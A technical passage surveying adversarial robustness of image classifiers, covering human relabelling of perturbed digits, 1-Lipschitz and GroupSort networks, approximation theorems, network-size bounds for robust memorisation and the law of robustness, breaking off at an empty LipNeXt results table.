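Even if the distribution were perfectly separated, the distance between two images would not determine how people would label the images between them. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for small perturbations that change the correct label. For each of 100 MNIST test digits, they found the training image of another class that came closest after small rotations and shifts, and used it to alter the digit by at most a fixed ℓ∞ distance. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled the results, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

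| ℓ∞ budget | Success rate, automated | Success rate, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Half the minimum separation of MNIST is about 0.37, so the classifier built from the distances would keep the original label for every digit perturbed by up to 0.3. At a perturbation of 0.3, people read a fifth or more of the digits as a different digit, but the original labels would all still count as correct in robust accuracy.

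Tramèr and colleagues found this behaviour in a real network with a certified robust accuracy of 87% at radius 0.4. On their 100 automated examples at that radius, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched the human label only 63% of the time. On the hand-made examples, the labels matched 12% of the time. The certificates were valid, but they guaranteed an unchanged label even for some images whose correct label had changed.

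MNIST digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white, and Tramèr and colleagues note that even an infinite dataset of this kind might not contain their altered digits. The MNIST distribution could therefore be separated even if the wider set of images that people recognise as digits is not. Standardising images in this way can also create shortcuts. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST and is robust to ℓ∞ perturbations of 0.4, but it presumably has little to do with what makes a digit an 8.

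In principle, the problem would be solved by a distance measure under which images of the same class were always closer to each other than to images of any other class, because the nearest-neighbour rule would then never be wrong. For this reason, as Tramèr and colleagues prove, finding such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task.

In CIFAR-10, half the minimum separation is about 27/255. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which ℓ∞ noise of 25/255 reliably fooled people on this dataset, so a classifier with the full certified radius would again guarantee some wrong labels. The usual radius of 8/255 is much smaller, but Bartoldson and colleagues found label changes there too. They asked three people and GPT-4 to classify the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label,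 or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images, or 7.3% of the test set, were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class.

All three people were on the research team, so the figure is only a rough estimate. If it is about right, a classifier with 100% robust accuracy at 8/255 would have to give hundreds of images a label that people can no longer see in them. Such a classifier exists for this test set because the images are far enough apart, but reaching that score would not make it better at identifying what the images show. At the much smaller ℓ2 radius of 36/255, this problem is probably negligible.

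### The argument from human vision

Prach and Lampert give a reason to expect that robust classifiers exist, and it doesn't depend on measured distances. People recognise objects accurately, small perturbations rarely affect their judgements, and those judgements supply the labels. Prach and Lampert therefore call the human visual system proof that classifiers with high robust accuracy exist.

If this is right, it also supports the case for 1-Lipschitz classifiers. With two classes, the signed distance to people's decision boundary is a 1-Lipschitz function that gives the same labels as people do, and it certifies each label out to the nearest point where people would change it.

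Tsipras and colleagues had already questioned the premise. On some benchmarks people are less accurate than neural networks, possibly because the networks use brittle features that people ignore. In that case human vision is robust but does not reach the highest possible accuracy, like the classifier in their example that uses only the strong feature. They also pointed out that even if a perfect classifier exists, networks may rely on brittle features and would then lose accuracy when robust training takes those features away.

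Bartoldson and colleagues' study gives a rough idea of human robustness on CIFAR-10. If people correctly classify all 7,371 attacked images that the network got right, their average accuracy on the attacked test set is 90.46%, compared with the network's 73.71%. This probably overstates human robustness, because the attacks targeted the network, and an adversary who could search for images that fool a particular person would presumably find more. Human vision is therefore good evidence that robust accuracy at 8/255 can be much higher than current networks achieve, but not that it can reach 100%.

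## Rescaling, approximation and fitting by neural networks

The classifier in the separation argument is a formula over stored images, but researchers want a neural network that does the same job. Every network can be rescaled to be 1-Lipschitz without changing any prediction, but this guarantees almost nothing about robustness. It is easy to confuse this fact with the stronger claim that, when classes are separated, some 1-Lipschitz network labels every image correctly with a certified radius close to half the separation. The proof of the stronger claim depends on the choice of activation function.

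### Dividing the scores by the Lipschitz constant

If a network g has Lipschitz constant L, then g/L is 1-Lipschitz, because dividing a function by L divides all its slopes by L. The largest score stays the largest, so every input keeps its label. Béthune and colleagues point out that g/L therefore has the same accuracy as g and the same robustness to attacks. So a 1-Lipschitz function can reach any accuracy that an ordinary network can.

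Rescaling works because a label depends only on which score is largest. In regression, the size of the output matters, so the 1-Lipschitz constraint limits which functions a network can fit. For example, no 1-Lipschitz network can output 2x for every input x.

Rescaling doesn't change the certified radius either, because the margin and the Lipschitz constant shrink by the same factor. Suppose a two-class network gives an image a score of 5, and the best available bound on its Lipschitz constant is 10,000. The certified radius is 5/10,000 = 0.0005. After division by 10,000 the score is 0.0005, the bound is 1, and the radius is still 0.0005. An ℓ2 perturbation of that length can move a single pixel value by about an eighth of a grey level, which is less than an ordinary image file can record. To certify the usual radius of 36/255, the original score would have to be about 1,400. (With one score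 per class and a margin of 5, the factor √2 lowers the radius further, to 0.00035.)

*A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) reports bounds of this size, from about 52,500 to 195,600, for versions of ResNet-18, a standard image network, on ImageNet.

A tiny certificate does not prove that the network is fragile. In the experiments by Chiron and colleagues, the CIFAR-10 network with constant 128 had a certified robust accuracy of only 0.8% at radius 36/255. Yet its accuracy against AutoAttack was 32.8% at radius 0.5, which is more than three times 36/255, compared with 0.3% for an ordinary ResNet-18.

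Rescaling a network leaves its labels unchanged but changes the probabilities it assigns to them. Suppose there are ten classes and the correct one scores 5 higher than each of the others. Softmax then gives the correct class a probability of 94%, and the cross-entropy loss is 0.06. Dividing the scores by 10,000 lowers the probability to 10.0% and raises the loss to 2.30, the same as for a uniform guess. Training with this loss would therefore strongly favor the original network over the rescaled one. Chiron and colleagues measured a milder version of this effect in their network with Lipschitz constant 1, whose average confidence was 23 percentage points below its accuracy.

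Minimizing the loss without a Lipschitz constraint pushes a network's Lipschitz constant up, because once the network labels every training image correctly, multiplying all its scores by a number above 1 lowers the loss further. Béthune and colleagues prove that if the loss of an unconstrained two-class network approaches zero on a training set that contains both labels, its Lipschitz constant must grow without limit. In their MNIST experiment, the norm of the weights grew fivefold over 25 passes through the data, while validation accuracy stayed around 99%. They blame the default scale of the loss for part of the poor accuracy that earlier studies found in 1-Lipschitz networks.

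### ReLU networks and the absolute value

Dividing the final scores by L makes the whole function 1-Lipschitz, but most Lipschitz networks limit each layer separately. With ReLU activations, this stricter rule does not exclude any decision boundary either. For any positive c, ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z), so dividing each weight matrix by its norm and adjusting the biases to match only divides the output by the product of the norms.

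However, the stricter rule excludes some 1-Lipschitz functions. One such rule limits the ∞-norm of each weight matrix to 1, so the absolute values of the weights going into any unit add up to at most 1. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation*, credit Huster and colleagues with showing that ReLU networks under this rule cannot even approximate the absolute value |x|.

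The obvious way to build |x| is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The output weights are 1 and 1, which add up to 2, so the rule forces the network to halve them and the result is ½|x|. More layers do not help, and a short calculation shows why. For a function h of one number, define its bend as

h(1) + h(−1) − 2h(0).

The bend of |x| is 2. In a ReLU network that obeys the rule, the bend of every unit lies between −1 and 1:

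1. The first layer computes linear functions, whose bend is 0.
2. A later unit adds up earlier outputs, with weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. If the earlier bends lie between −1 and 1, so does the bend of the sum.
3. ReLU keeps the bend in this range. It can increase the bend only by replacing a negative value at 1 or −1 with zero. That side then contributes nothing positive, and the other side contributes at most 1 because the function is 1-Lipschitz. ReLU can reduce the bend only by replacing a negative value at 0 with zero, and the new bend is then at least 0.

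If a network is within e of |x| on [−1, 1], its bend is at least 2 − 4e. The bend cannot exceed 1, so e is at least ¼ at any depth. The function ½|x| + ¼ has an error of exactly ¼.

In a classifier, this limitation reduces the certified radius but not the accuracy. Suppose that images are single numbers, with positive images at −2 and 2 and a negative image at 0. The function |x| − 1 labels all three correctly with a certified radius of 1. A ReLU network under the rule can compute ½|x| − ½, which gives the same labels everywhere but certifies a radius of only ½. By the same bend calculation on the points −2, 0 and 2, no such network can certify a radius above ½ for all three images. The "representational limitations" that Huster and colleagues described therefore apply to these networks, but they limit how much robustness can be certified.

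Anil and colleagues propose replacing ReLU with GroupSort, an activation that sorts values within small groups. (MaxMin is the version with groups of two.) The absolute value of x is the larger of x and −x, so a network can represent |x| exactly by computing x and −x in the first layer, sorting them, and outputting the larger one. Each unit has a single nonzero weight, either 1 or −1, so the network satisfies the rule.

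ReLU bends a function by flattening one side of it, and later layers cannot recover the lost slope under the Lipschitz constraint. Sorting loses no slope because it only rearranges values. It can also reproduce ReLU, as Tanielian and Biau (2020) note in *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks*, because the larger of a value and zero is the ReLU of that value.

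### Approximating the distance-based classifier

The classical universal approximation theorem says that an ordinary two-layer network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. Anil and colleagues explain that this doesn't carry over to Lipschitz networks, because the constructions behind it typically have large Lipschitz constants. They proved a separate theorem for networks whose activation function sorts values in pairs. In the first layer, each unit must be 1-Lipschitz in the chosen input norm. In later layers, the absolute values of the weights into each unit must sum to at most 1. Every unit is then a 1-Lipschitz function of the image, and such networks can approximate any real-valued 1-Lipschitz function.

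In ℓ2, the distance-based classifier depends on the distances from an input x to the stored images xᵢ. Each distance is the largest value of u·(x − xᵢ) over all unit vectors u, and a large enough finite set of these vectors gives nearly the same value.

1. The first layer computes u·(x − xᵢ) for each stored image and each chosen direction. These are linear functions with slope 1.
2. Sorting layers find the largest value for each image, which is approximately its distance from x.
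3. More sorting layers find the smallest distance within each class.
4. The last layer takes half the difference between the two class distances. Its weights are ½ and −½, whose absolute values add up to 1.

In ℓ∞, a sorting network can reproduce the distance-based classifier exactly, because the ℓ∞ distance between two CIFAR-10 images is the largest of 6,144 linear functions (the difference in each of the 3,072 values and its negative). The network can therefore certify the full radius of 0.106 on the CIFAR-10 training set, but it would be enormous.

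A similar construction works for any 1-Lipschitz function. The formula for the largest Lipschitz extension, minᵢ (yᵢ + ‖x − xᵢ‖), uses only distances, constants and a minimum. If the xᵢ form a fine grid and the yᵢ are the function's values there, the formula closely approximates the function.

When the network is only an approximation, it loses at most the approximation error from its certified radius. Let f be the two-class distance-based score, which is at least r on every positive image and at most −r on every negative one. Let N be a 1-Lipschitz network that differs from f by at most r/2 anywhere. Then

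N(x) ≥ r − r/2 = r/2 on positive images, and N(x) ≤ −r/2 on negative images.

Every label is correct, and since N is 1-Lipschitz, the certified radius is |N(x)| ≥ r/2. More generally, an error of at most η leaves a radius of at least r − η, so a good enough approximation keeps nearly all of r. The error must be small at every image, not just on average, and Béthune and colleagues state that the approximation theorem guarantees this. Their corollary establishes only that a 1-Lipschitz network can achieve zero classification error on separated classes, and the calculation above also gives a certified radius.

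For CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞, r/2 is 0.053, or 13.5/255, which is still more than the usual radius of 8/255. In ℓ2, r is at least 1 according to calculations by Dai and colleagues, apart from any exceptions hidden by rounding. An approximation within r/2 would then certify a radius of 0.5, compared with the usual 0.141.

The theorem covers a single output, but CIFAR-10 has ten classes. *Deep backward multistep high-order regression methods* (2026), a paper on solving differential equations, applies the theorem to each output separately. It notes that the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of the whole vector can then be as large as the square root of the number of outputs, the same factor as for the plain distance scores.

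The certificate for scores that are separately 1-Lipschitz, which is half the margin, avoids this penalty. If the score for each class i approximates −dist(x, class i) within η, then at an image in the dataset the correct score is at least −η and every other score is at most −2r + η. The margin is at least 2r − 2η, so the certified radius is at least r − η, the same as with two classes. The existence of an accurate and robust ten-class network therefore does not depend on the unresolved question about vectors of scores.

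Most of the networks that people train use orthogonal matrices, which need not satisfy the theorem's rule. For example, a rotation by 45 degrees has a row with entries 0.71 and 0.71, which add up to 1.41. Anil and colleagues left open whether sorting networks with a limit on the spectral norm, the usual choice in ℓ2, can also approximate every 1-Lipschitz function, but in experiments they found none that these networks failed to approximate. Such networks can produce |x| exactly by using the weights (1, −1)/√2 in both layers, since these weights have norm 1.

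Depth is another difference from the classical theorem. Finding the largest of many values by sorting pairs takes more layers as the number of values grows. According to *Universal Lipschitz Approximation in Bounded Depth Neural Networks* (2019), nobody had yet proved that a fixed number of layers is enough for all Lipschitz functions. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) fixes the width instead. It proves universal approximation for a family of 1-Lipschitz residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input, with a width only three more than the number of input values.

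### Fitting real datasets

These theorems show that suitable networks exist, but not that training can find them. Three experiments tested whether it can, by training networks to fit a fixed set of images regardless of how well they would perform on new ones.

Béthune and colleagues trained a 1-Lipschitz network on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with a hundred classes, after replacing the labels with random ones. It reached 99.96% accuracy. The network had to memorise the labels, since guessing would be right only 1% of the time. Rescaling implies that a 1-Lipschitz function can fit the random labels if any ordinary network can. The experiment shows that gradient training can find such a function under the constraint. This is evidence only about accuracy, because a network can memorise every label with margins too small for a useful certificate.

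To test whether standard architectures could be both accurate and robust on the test images of their datasets, Yang and colleagues gave the training procedure access to those images, an advantage they call unfair. They used a version of robust self-training, which adds the loss on each image to a multiple of the loss on its worst perturbed copy. They trained a 40-layer residual network for 60 epochs (passes through the data) on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and a smaller convolutional network for 40 epochs on MNIST.

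| Dataset | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy without attack | ℓ∞ radius of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.99% | 100% | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 99.90% | 100% | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 99.98% | 99.99% | 0.1 |

On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on one test image in 10,000. Yang and colleagues conclude that neural networks can implement the robust classifiers guaranteed by their theorem. The result also suggests that CIFAR-10 test images with different labels are more than 2ε apart, which they had not measured directly.

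The networks had no Lipschitz constraint and no certificates, so a stronger attack might find more errors. The experiment supports the claim that standard networks can fit 10,000 images robustly, but it doesn't show that a 1-Lipschitz network of similar size could certify the same result.

Prach and Lampert provide that missing evidence, though for ℓ2 and for training images. They wanted to test the suspicion that robust networks perform poorly because they lack the capacity to fit the data. They trained two 1-Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10, one convolutional and the other an MLP, in which every unit in a layer receives input from the whole previous layer. Three choices made it easier to fit the images robustly:

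- They trained for 3,000 epochs, and found that a robust fit does seem to require very long training.
- They switched off data augmentation, which normally crops and flips each image at random and blanks out a patch. The network therefore had to fit only the 50,000 original images.
- They raised the offset in the loss (the target margin) from their usual ¼ to √2, which corresponds to a certified radius of 1.

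Both networks fitted the training images robustly. The MLP's certified robust accuracy on them was almost perfect even at radius 1, about seven times the usual radius. Dai and colleagues calculated that conflicts between CIFAR-10 training images begin between radii 2 and 3, so radius 1 is between a third and half of the largest radius at which any classifier could protect all these images. Unlike the other two experiments, this one shows 1-Lipschitz networks fitting real labels with large certified radii.

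Another experiment by Prach and Lampert suggests that the distances between images do set the limit. They split the CIFAR-10 images into principal components, which are directions in pixel space ordered by how much the images vary along them, and kept only the last 1,024 of the 3,072. These contain 0.02% of the variance, so typical distances between images shrink about seventyfold. An ordinary network could still fit 99% of the training labels, but a 1-Lipschitz network had 0% certified robust accuracy on the training images.

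By contrast, the first 16 components contain 72% of the variance. A 1-Lipschitz network using only these components reached 97% certified robust accuracy on the training images without augmentation, but only 64% with it, so the task is much harder when each image appears in many versions.

Prach and Lampert caution that their networks have enough capacity to fit the available training images, but may not have enough for the underlying distribution. A network that fits 50,000 images robustly might be too small to fit a hundred times as many. They expect larger models to help once datasets are a few orders of magnitude larger. They conclude that capacity is not what currently limits their accuracy, since the same networks did much worse on test images than on training images.

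This seems to conflict with Hu and colleagues' report that Lipschitz models often underfit even datasets as small as CIFAR-100. Both observations can be right, because a network may have enough capacity and still underfit when trained with augmentation, a poorly scaled loss or too few epochs. Moreover, the evidence for a robust fit comes from CIFAR-10, whereas ImageNet has far more images and a hundred times as many classes.

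### Accuracy on new images without certificates

If the Lipschitz constraint does not limit which labels a network can give, a 1-Lipschitz network trained only for accuracy should also be nearly as accurate as an ordinary one on new images. This is largely true on CIFAR-10, where Béthune and colleagues reached 88.2% validation accuracy with a small 1-Lipschitz convolutional network after adjusting the scale of the loss. The network did not use residual connections, batch normalisation or dropout, which are common aids to training.

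Prach and Lampert came closer still, with 93.2% accuracy, compared with 94% for their standard convolutional network. They used a loss that divides the scores by their own standard deviation plus a constant t. At t = 0 the overall size of the scores does not affect the loss, so the network can make them tiny without increasing it. The network with 93.2% accuracy was trained this way, and its certified robust accuracy was zero. At t = 0.1 small scores increase the loss, and the same architecture reached 76.8% accuracy and 61.7% certified robust accuracy. Both networks had the same constraint, so it cannot explain the second network's lower accuracy.

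They found that two other differences mattered a lot, especially in shorter training. Batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network during training, helps accuracy but is hard to combine with 1-Lipschitz layers. Certification also benefits from starting weights close to the identity, while high accuracy requires random starting weights. Differences like these may explain part of the remaining gap in the experiments by Chiron and colleagues, where an ordinary ResNet-18 reached 93.0% and the best constrained version 88.6%.

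In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison on a harder task, assigning a class to every pixel of the street scenes in the Cityscapes dataset. They built a Lipschitz version of DeepLabV3, a standard segmentation network. To limit its Lipschitz constant, they scaled down the outputs wherever branches of the network join, and replaced batch normalisation with layers that only subtract the mean. They then trained it for accuracy alone.

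| Network | Pixels labelled correctly | Mean overlap with the true regions |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz | 92.07% | 51.80% |
| Ordinary | 94.41% | 64.55% |

For each class, the second measure divides the overlap between the predicted and true regions by their combined area. It then averages over the classes, so a small class such as pedestrians counts as much as the road. The much larger gap on this measure suggests that the Lipschitz network had the most trouble with small or rare objects. Massena and colleagues also found its predictions too brittle for meaningful certificates, so they used a different loss scale for the certified networks in the rest of their study.

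There seems to be no published ImageNet result for a 1-Lipschitz network trained only for accuracy. The best accuracies come from networks trained for certified robustness, and they depend heavily on the target radius. The two-billion-parameter LipNeXt of Hu and colleagues reached 57.0% when trained for radius 36/255 and 41.0% when trained for radius 1. Two earlier designs, LiResNet and BRONet, reached 45.6% and 49.3% at the smaller radius without extra training images.

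The accuracy of 1-Lipschitz classifiers can exceed each of these figures. One of the ResNet-18 networks in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* has 66% accuracy on ImageNet and a Lipschitz bound of about 52,500. Dividing its scores by that bound gives a 1-Lipschitz classifier that is nine percentage points more accurate than LipNeXt. However, certifying an image at radius 36/255 would require a margin of at least about 10,500 before the division.

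## How large the network must be

For CIFAR-10, the obvious sorting network for the ℓ∞ distance-based classifier would need 307 million units in its first layer. Much smaller networks can classify the same training images robustly. For new images, the upper and lower bounds on network size are too far apart to give a useful estimate of the size that real datasets require.

These bounds describe how the number of parameters grows with the number of training images n and the number of pixel values d. They usually omit constant and logarithmic factors. The worked figures below do too, so they are rough orders of magnitude.

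### Protecting a ball around every training image

A network robustly memorises a dataset if it gives the correct label throughout a ball of radius ε around each of the n training images. This is possible for any ε below r, half the minimum separation. The difficulty depends on the ratio ρ = ε/r, because scaling all the images by the same factor changes neither the ratio nor the network size needed.

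Without robustness, a ReLU network can memorise any n distinct points with about √n parameters, plus about d for the connections to the input, and this is the best possible. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, give the following upper bounds for robust memorisation in ℓ2, again leaving out the d input connections:

| Ratio ρ = ε/r | Parameters that suffice |
|---|---|
| up to 1/(5n√d) | √n |
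| from there to 1/(5√d) | n · d^(1/4) · √ρ |
| from there to 1 | n · d² · ρ⁴ |

In the first row, robustness doesn't require a larger network. The networks in the second row may be wrong on a tiny share of each ball. One can make that share arbitrarily small, but an adversary would look for those points, so the result covers random perturbations but not attacks.

Kim and colleagues also prove that a network size that works for every dataset must be at least of order

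(ρ² · min(n, d) + 1) · d + min(1/√(1 − ρ²), √d) · √n.

For CIFAR-10, Dai and colleagues' calculations put r at 2 or more in ℓ2, if their zero error at that radius is exact. With the usual ε of 0.141, the ratio ρ is about 0.07. This is in the third row, where the upper bound is about 12 million parameters and the lower bound is about 50,000. As ρ approaches 1, the bounds rise to about 470 billion and 9 million.

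The upper bounds rely on projecting the images onto fewer dimensions. A suitable projection from d to m dimensions shrinks the distances between images by a factor of roughly √(m/d), while the balls around them keep their radius. The balls stay apart as long as m is at least a constant times ρ²d. A network can then classify the projected images with width proportional to m instead of d. When ρ is very small, m need only be of order log n, and the construction divides the projected space into numbered cells and memorises one label per cell.

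The first term of the lower bound comes from a dataset with one class at the origin and the other at the d points that have a single coordinate equal to 1 and the rest 0. If the first layer has m units, the network gives the same output for any two inputs whose difference lies in the null space of that layer's weight matrix, which has at least d − m dimensions. The squared distances from the d points to the null space add up to at most m, so at least one point is within √(m/d) of it. If ρ exceeds √(m/d), the ball of radius ρ around that point contains an input with the same output as the origin, so the network cannot classify both balls correctly. The first layer therefore needs at least ρ²d units, each with d weights.

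The requirement is stricter in ℓ∞. Kim and colleagues show that for any ρ above ½, some datasets need a first layer with at least min(n − 1, d) units. MNIST with ε = 0.3 has a ρ of about 0.81, so a dataset with the same size and ρ could need 784 units. CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 has a ρ of about 0.30, so this result does not apply.

*Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization* (Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2025) studies width separately from the total number of parameters. A width of d + 6 is enough for every ε below r in ℓ2, if the network is deep enough. For widths k below d, the ratio a network can guarantee shrinks roughly like n^(−2/k), so a fixed ratio requires a width that grows with log n. The constants are too loose for much practical use, though. For 50,000 images, the impossibility result rules out only widths of 1 and 2.

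All these results are for the worst possible dataset, so real images may need fewer parameters. They also don't limit the network's Lipschitz constant, so a network of the stated size may be robust around every training image without providing a useful certificate.

### Protecting a whole distribution

Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, had already shown that a ReLU network with about nd nonzero weights can protect all training images at any radius below r/2. For CIFAR-10, nd is 154 million, or one weight per stored pixel value. (Kim and colleagues count zero weights as well, so the two totals are not directly comparable.)

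The network may need to be much larger when it has to classify every image that the distribution can produce correctly. If the supports of two classes are 2r apart, a ReLU network can reach 100% robust accuracy at any radius below r by approximating a rescaled distance-based score, but the size that Li and colleagues give for it grows exponentially with d. They also prove that some separated classes need exponential size even for ordinary accuracy, because the classes can interleave in an arbitrarily complicated pattern.

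Photographs can't be that bad, since networks of moderate size classify them accurately. Li and colleagues therefore turned to classes that a single linear function separates, and found that robust accuracy can still require exponential size. Their example works as follows:

1. Take a grid with K positions along each of the first d − 1 coordinates, with neighbouring points at least 2r apart. It has K^(d−1) points.
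2. Give each point a label, + or −, in any pattern at all.
3. Set the last coordinate slightly above ½ for points labelled + and slightly below ½ for points labelled −.
4. An ordinary classifier only has to check whether the last coordinate exceeds ½.
5. An adversary can set the last coordinate to exactly ½. A robust classifier must therefore find the label from the other coordinates, which means memorising the whole pattern.

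With d = 3 and K = 4, the grid has 16 points and 65,536 possible patterns. The largest number of points on which a network of fixed size can produce every pattern is its VC dimension, which grows at most polynomially with the number of parameters. The number of grid points grows exponentially with d, so the network's size must too. Li and colleagues extend the argument to networks that may misclassify a small constant share of the points.

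The CIFAR-10 separation of 0.212 in ℓ∞ allows K = 4, which gives a grid of about 10^1849 points in 3,072 dimensions. The lower bound on the number of parameters is roughly the sixth root of this, or more than 10^300. Prach and Lampert argue that people classify photographs robustly. If they are right, something the size of a brain is enough, and photographs are very different from this grid. The example still proves that neither separation nor the existence of an easy ordinary classifier guarantees that a robust classifier of reasonable size exists.

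Photographs may be simpler, for example by lying near a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer than d dimensions. Li and colleagues cite work that compressed MNIST digits to about 10 numbers each. For data on a manifold with k dimensions, they prove that a network size exponential in k is enough, up to a factor of log d in the exponent, and that some separated classes need a size exponential in k.

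Neither bound is informative for the standard datasets. The lower bound, of order (2r·√(d/k))^(−k/2), exceeds 1 only if the dimension k is greater than 4r²d, which is about 426 for MNIST and 138 for CIFAR-10. If k is 10, the lower bound for MNIST is trivial, while the upper bound is more than 10^100 if the hidden constant in its exponent is 1. The bounds don't determine whether a robust classifier for all handwritten digits needs a thousand parameters or more than any computer could store.

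Li and colleagues conjecture that networks lose robust accuracy on new images because practical models are not expressive enough, not because the training algorithms are poor. If so, larger networks should help more than additional training images. In the CIFAR-10 results below, however, additional images appear to help more.

### The law of robustness

A different line of work asks how large a network must be to fit noisy labels smoothly. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider a function f with p parameters that predicts labels between −1 and 1. Let σ² be the noise level, meaning the average variance of the label once the image is known. If the mean squared error of f on the training data is at most σ² − τ for some positive τ, then with high probability

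Lip(f) ≥ C · (τ/σ) · √(nd/p),

up to logarithmic factors, where Lip(f) is the Lipschitz constant in ℓ2 and C is a constant. If p is close to n, the Lipschitz constant must be of order √d. Keeping it at a fixed size requires about nd parameters, which is d times as many as fitting the labels without regard to smoothness.

The theorem assumes that the parameters are not astronomically large and that the images satisfy isoperimetry. Isoperimetry means that any L-Lipschitz function is nearly constant on the images, in the sense that its value differs from its average by more than t with probability at most 2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), for some constant c. High-dimensional Gaussian distributions and uniform distributions on spheres have this property. The theorem also allows mixtures of such distributions, which suits data with several classes.

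For labels that are random coin flips between −1 and 1, the proof is short:

1. By isoperimetry, an L-Lipschitz function cannot output both 1 and −1 often. One of the two has a probability of at most about exp(−d/L²).
2. About half the labels have the rare value, so a given function fits all n images with a probability of about exp(−nd/L²), ignoring constants in the exponent.
3. A family with p bounded parameters contains only about exp(p) noticeably different functions, up to logarithms in the exponent.
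4. Some function in the family is therefore likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L².

The bound is close to the best possible. Bubeck and Sellke place a smooth bump on each training image, with the sign of its label. If the images are far enough apart, the resulting function has a bounded Lipschitz constant. Storing the images and labels takes n(d + 1) numbers.

"A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" also gives an estimate of the number of parameters needed for real data, which it describes as highly speculative. MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, and multiplying these gives 47 million. But the digits vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways, so the estimate uses an effective dimension between 15 and 150, which lowers it to between 1 and 10 million. In experiments by Madry and colleagues, robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from 10% to 90% at about 200,000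 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. The estimate is roughly right, and much closer than the 60,000 parameters predicted by a rule of one per image.

For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke assume 14 million images and an effective dimension of about a hundredth of the 200,000 pixel values, which gives an estimate of 10 to 100 billion parameters for a robust network. Robust networks at the time had between 100 million and 1 billion, so they suggested that ImageNet might lack good robust models simply because nobody had trained a large enough network.

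Both inputs are uncertain. The thousand-class version of ImageNet that most researchers use has only about 1.3 million training images, which lowers the estimate to between 1 and 10 billion parameters. Bubeck and Sellke also cite a measured effective dimension of only about 40. With that figure and 1.3 million images, about 50 million parameters would be enough.

The factor d depends on the assumption of isoperimetry. In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) dropped this assumption and proved only that the Lipschitz constant must be at least of order √(n/p), which leaves open whether about n parameters are enough. They note that networks with a million parameters can fit CIFAR-10 robustly. They also proved a lower bound of order n^(1/d) for networks of any size, but n^(1/d) is only 1.004 for CIFAR-10.

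### Separated classes with correct labels

The law of robustness does not apply when each image determines its label, because the noise level is then zero and no function can have an error below zero. Bubeck and Sellke say that the assumption of label noise is necessary, because without noise a small family might contain a smooth function that is right everywhere. For example, suppose the label is always the first coordinate, which is 1 for one class and −1 for the other. The function f(x) = x₁ is then 1-Lipschitz and fits any number of images with at most d parameters.

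Correct labels remove the obstacle; separation alone would not. CIFAR-10 images remain separated when their labels are shuffled, but a network that fits the shuffled labels smoothly is subject to the law if the images satisfy isoperimetry. Real datasets are in between, and Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that about 3.3% of the labels in widely used ones are wrong. With two classes and random errors at that rate, σ² is about 0.13, so fitting every wrong label smoothly would take about an eighth as many parameters as fitting coin flips. This requirement does not apply to a classifier that disagrees with the wrong labels.

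Later versions of the law keep a similar assumption. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) adapts the law to classifiers by replacing the Lipschitz constant with the average distance from an image to the decision boundary, which does not change when the scores are rescaled. It again finds that fitting the data with a large average distance takes about nd parameters. The theorem assumes that every classifier in the family has some error on the distribution. Label noise can cause this error, but so can a family too simple to contain an accurate classifier, so the theorem can apply even when the labels are clean. It does not apply if the family contains the perfect classifier whose existence follows from the separation argument, which leaves open how large such a family must be.

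*A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) extends the original law by removing the limit on the size of the weights for two-layer networks with ReLU or any other piecewise-linear activation. With m hidden units, the Lipschitz constant must be at least of order √(n/m), up to one logarithmic factor. Shmalo also constructs a network with 2n hidden units and a bounded Lipschitz constant for separated high-dimensional data, which nearly matches the bound. The limit on the weights cannot simply be dropped for deeper networks, because Bubeck and Sellke found three-layer networks with very large weights that violate the law.

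*Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) weakens the other assumptions one at a time, allowing heavier-tailed data, uneven mixtures, several outputs and images that are not independent. All four extensions still require label noise. Peter also cites work by Bombari and colleagues in which one type of model stayed non-robust however many parameters it had, so reaching nd parameters does not guarantee robustness.

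Bubeck and Sellke think the law might hold without noise, but that proving this would require studying how networks learn as well as what they can represent. For now, no version of the law rules out a small 1-Lipschitz network that perfectly classifies separated, correctly labelled images.

### LipNeXt at different sizes

LipNeXt makes it possible to compare these estimates with 1-Lipschitz networks of up to two billion parameters. Earlier designs used much of their computing time to keep weight matrices orthogonal. Hu and colleagues reduce this time by approximating each update with a short series and correcting the accumulated error once per epoch. They also replace convolutions with one-pixel shifts of some of the features. They prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves distances only if it shifts the image, with or without flipping its sign. An epoch on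 ImageNet took 17.8 minutes for the two-billion-parameter network, normalised to one machine with eight H100 processors, compared with 10.5 minutes for BRONet with 86 million parameters.

On CIFAR-10, the results by size were:

| Parameters | Generated training images | Accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
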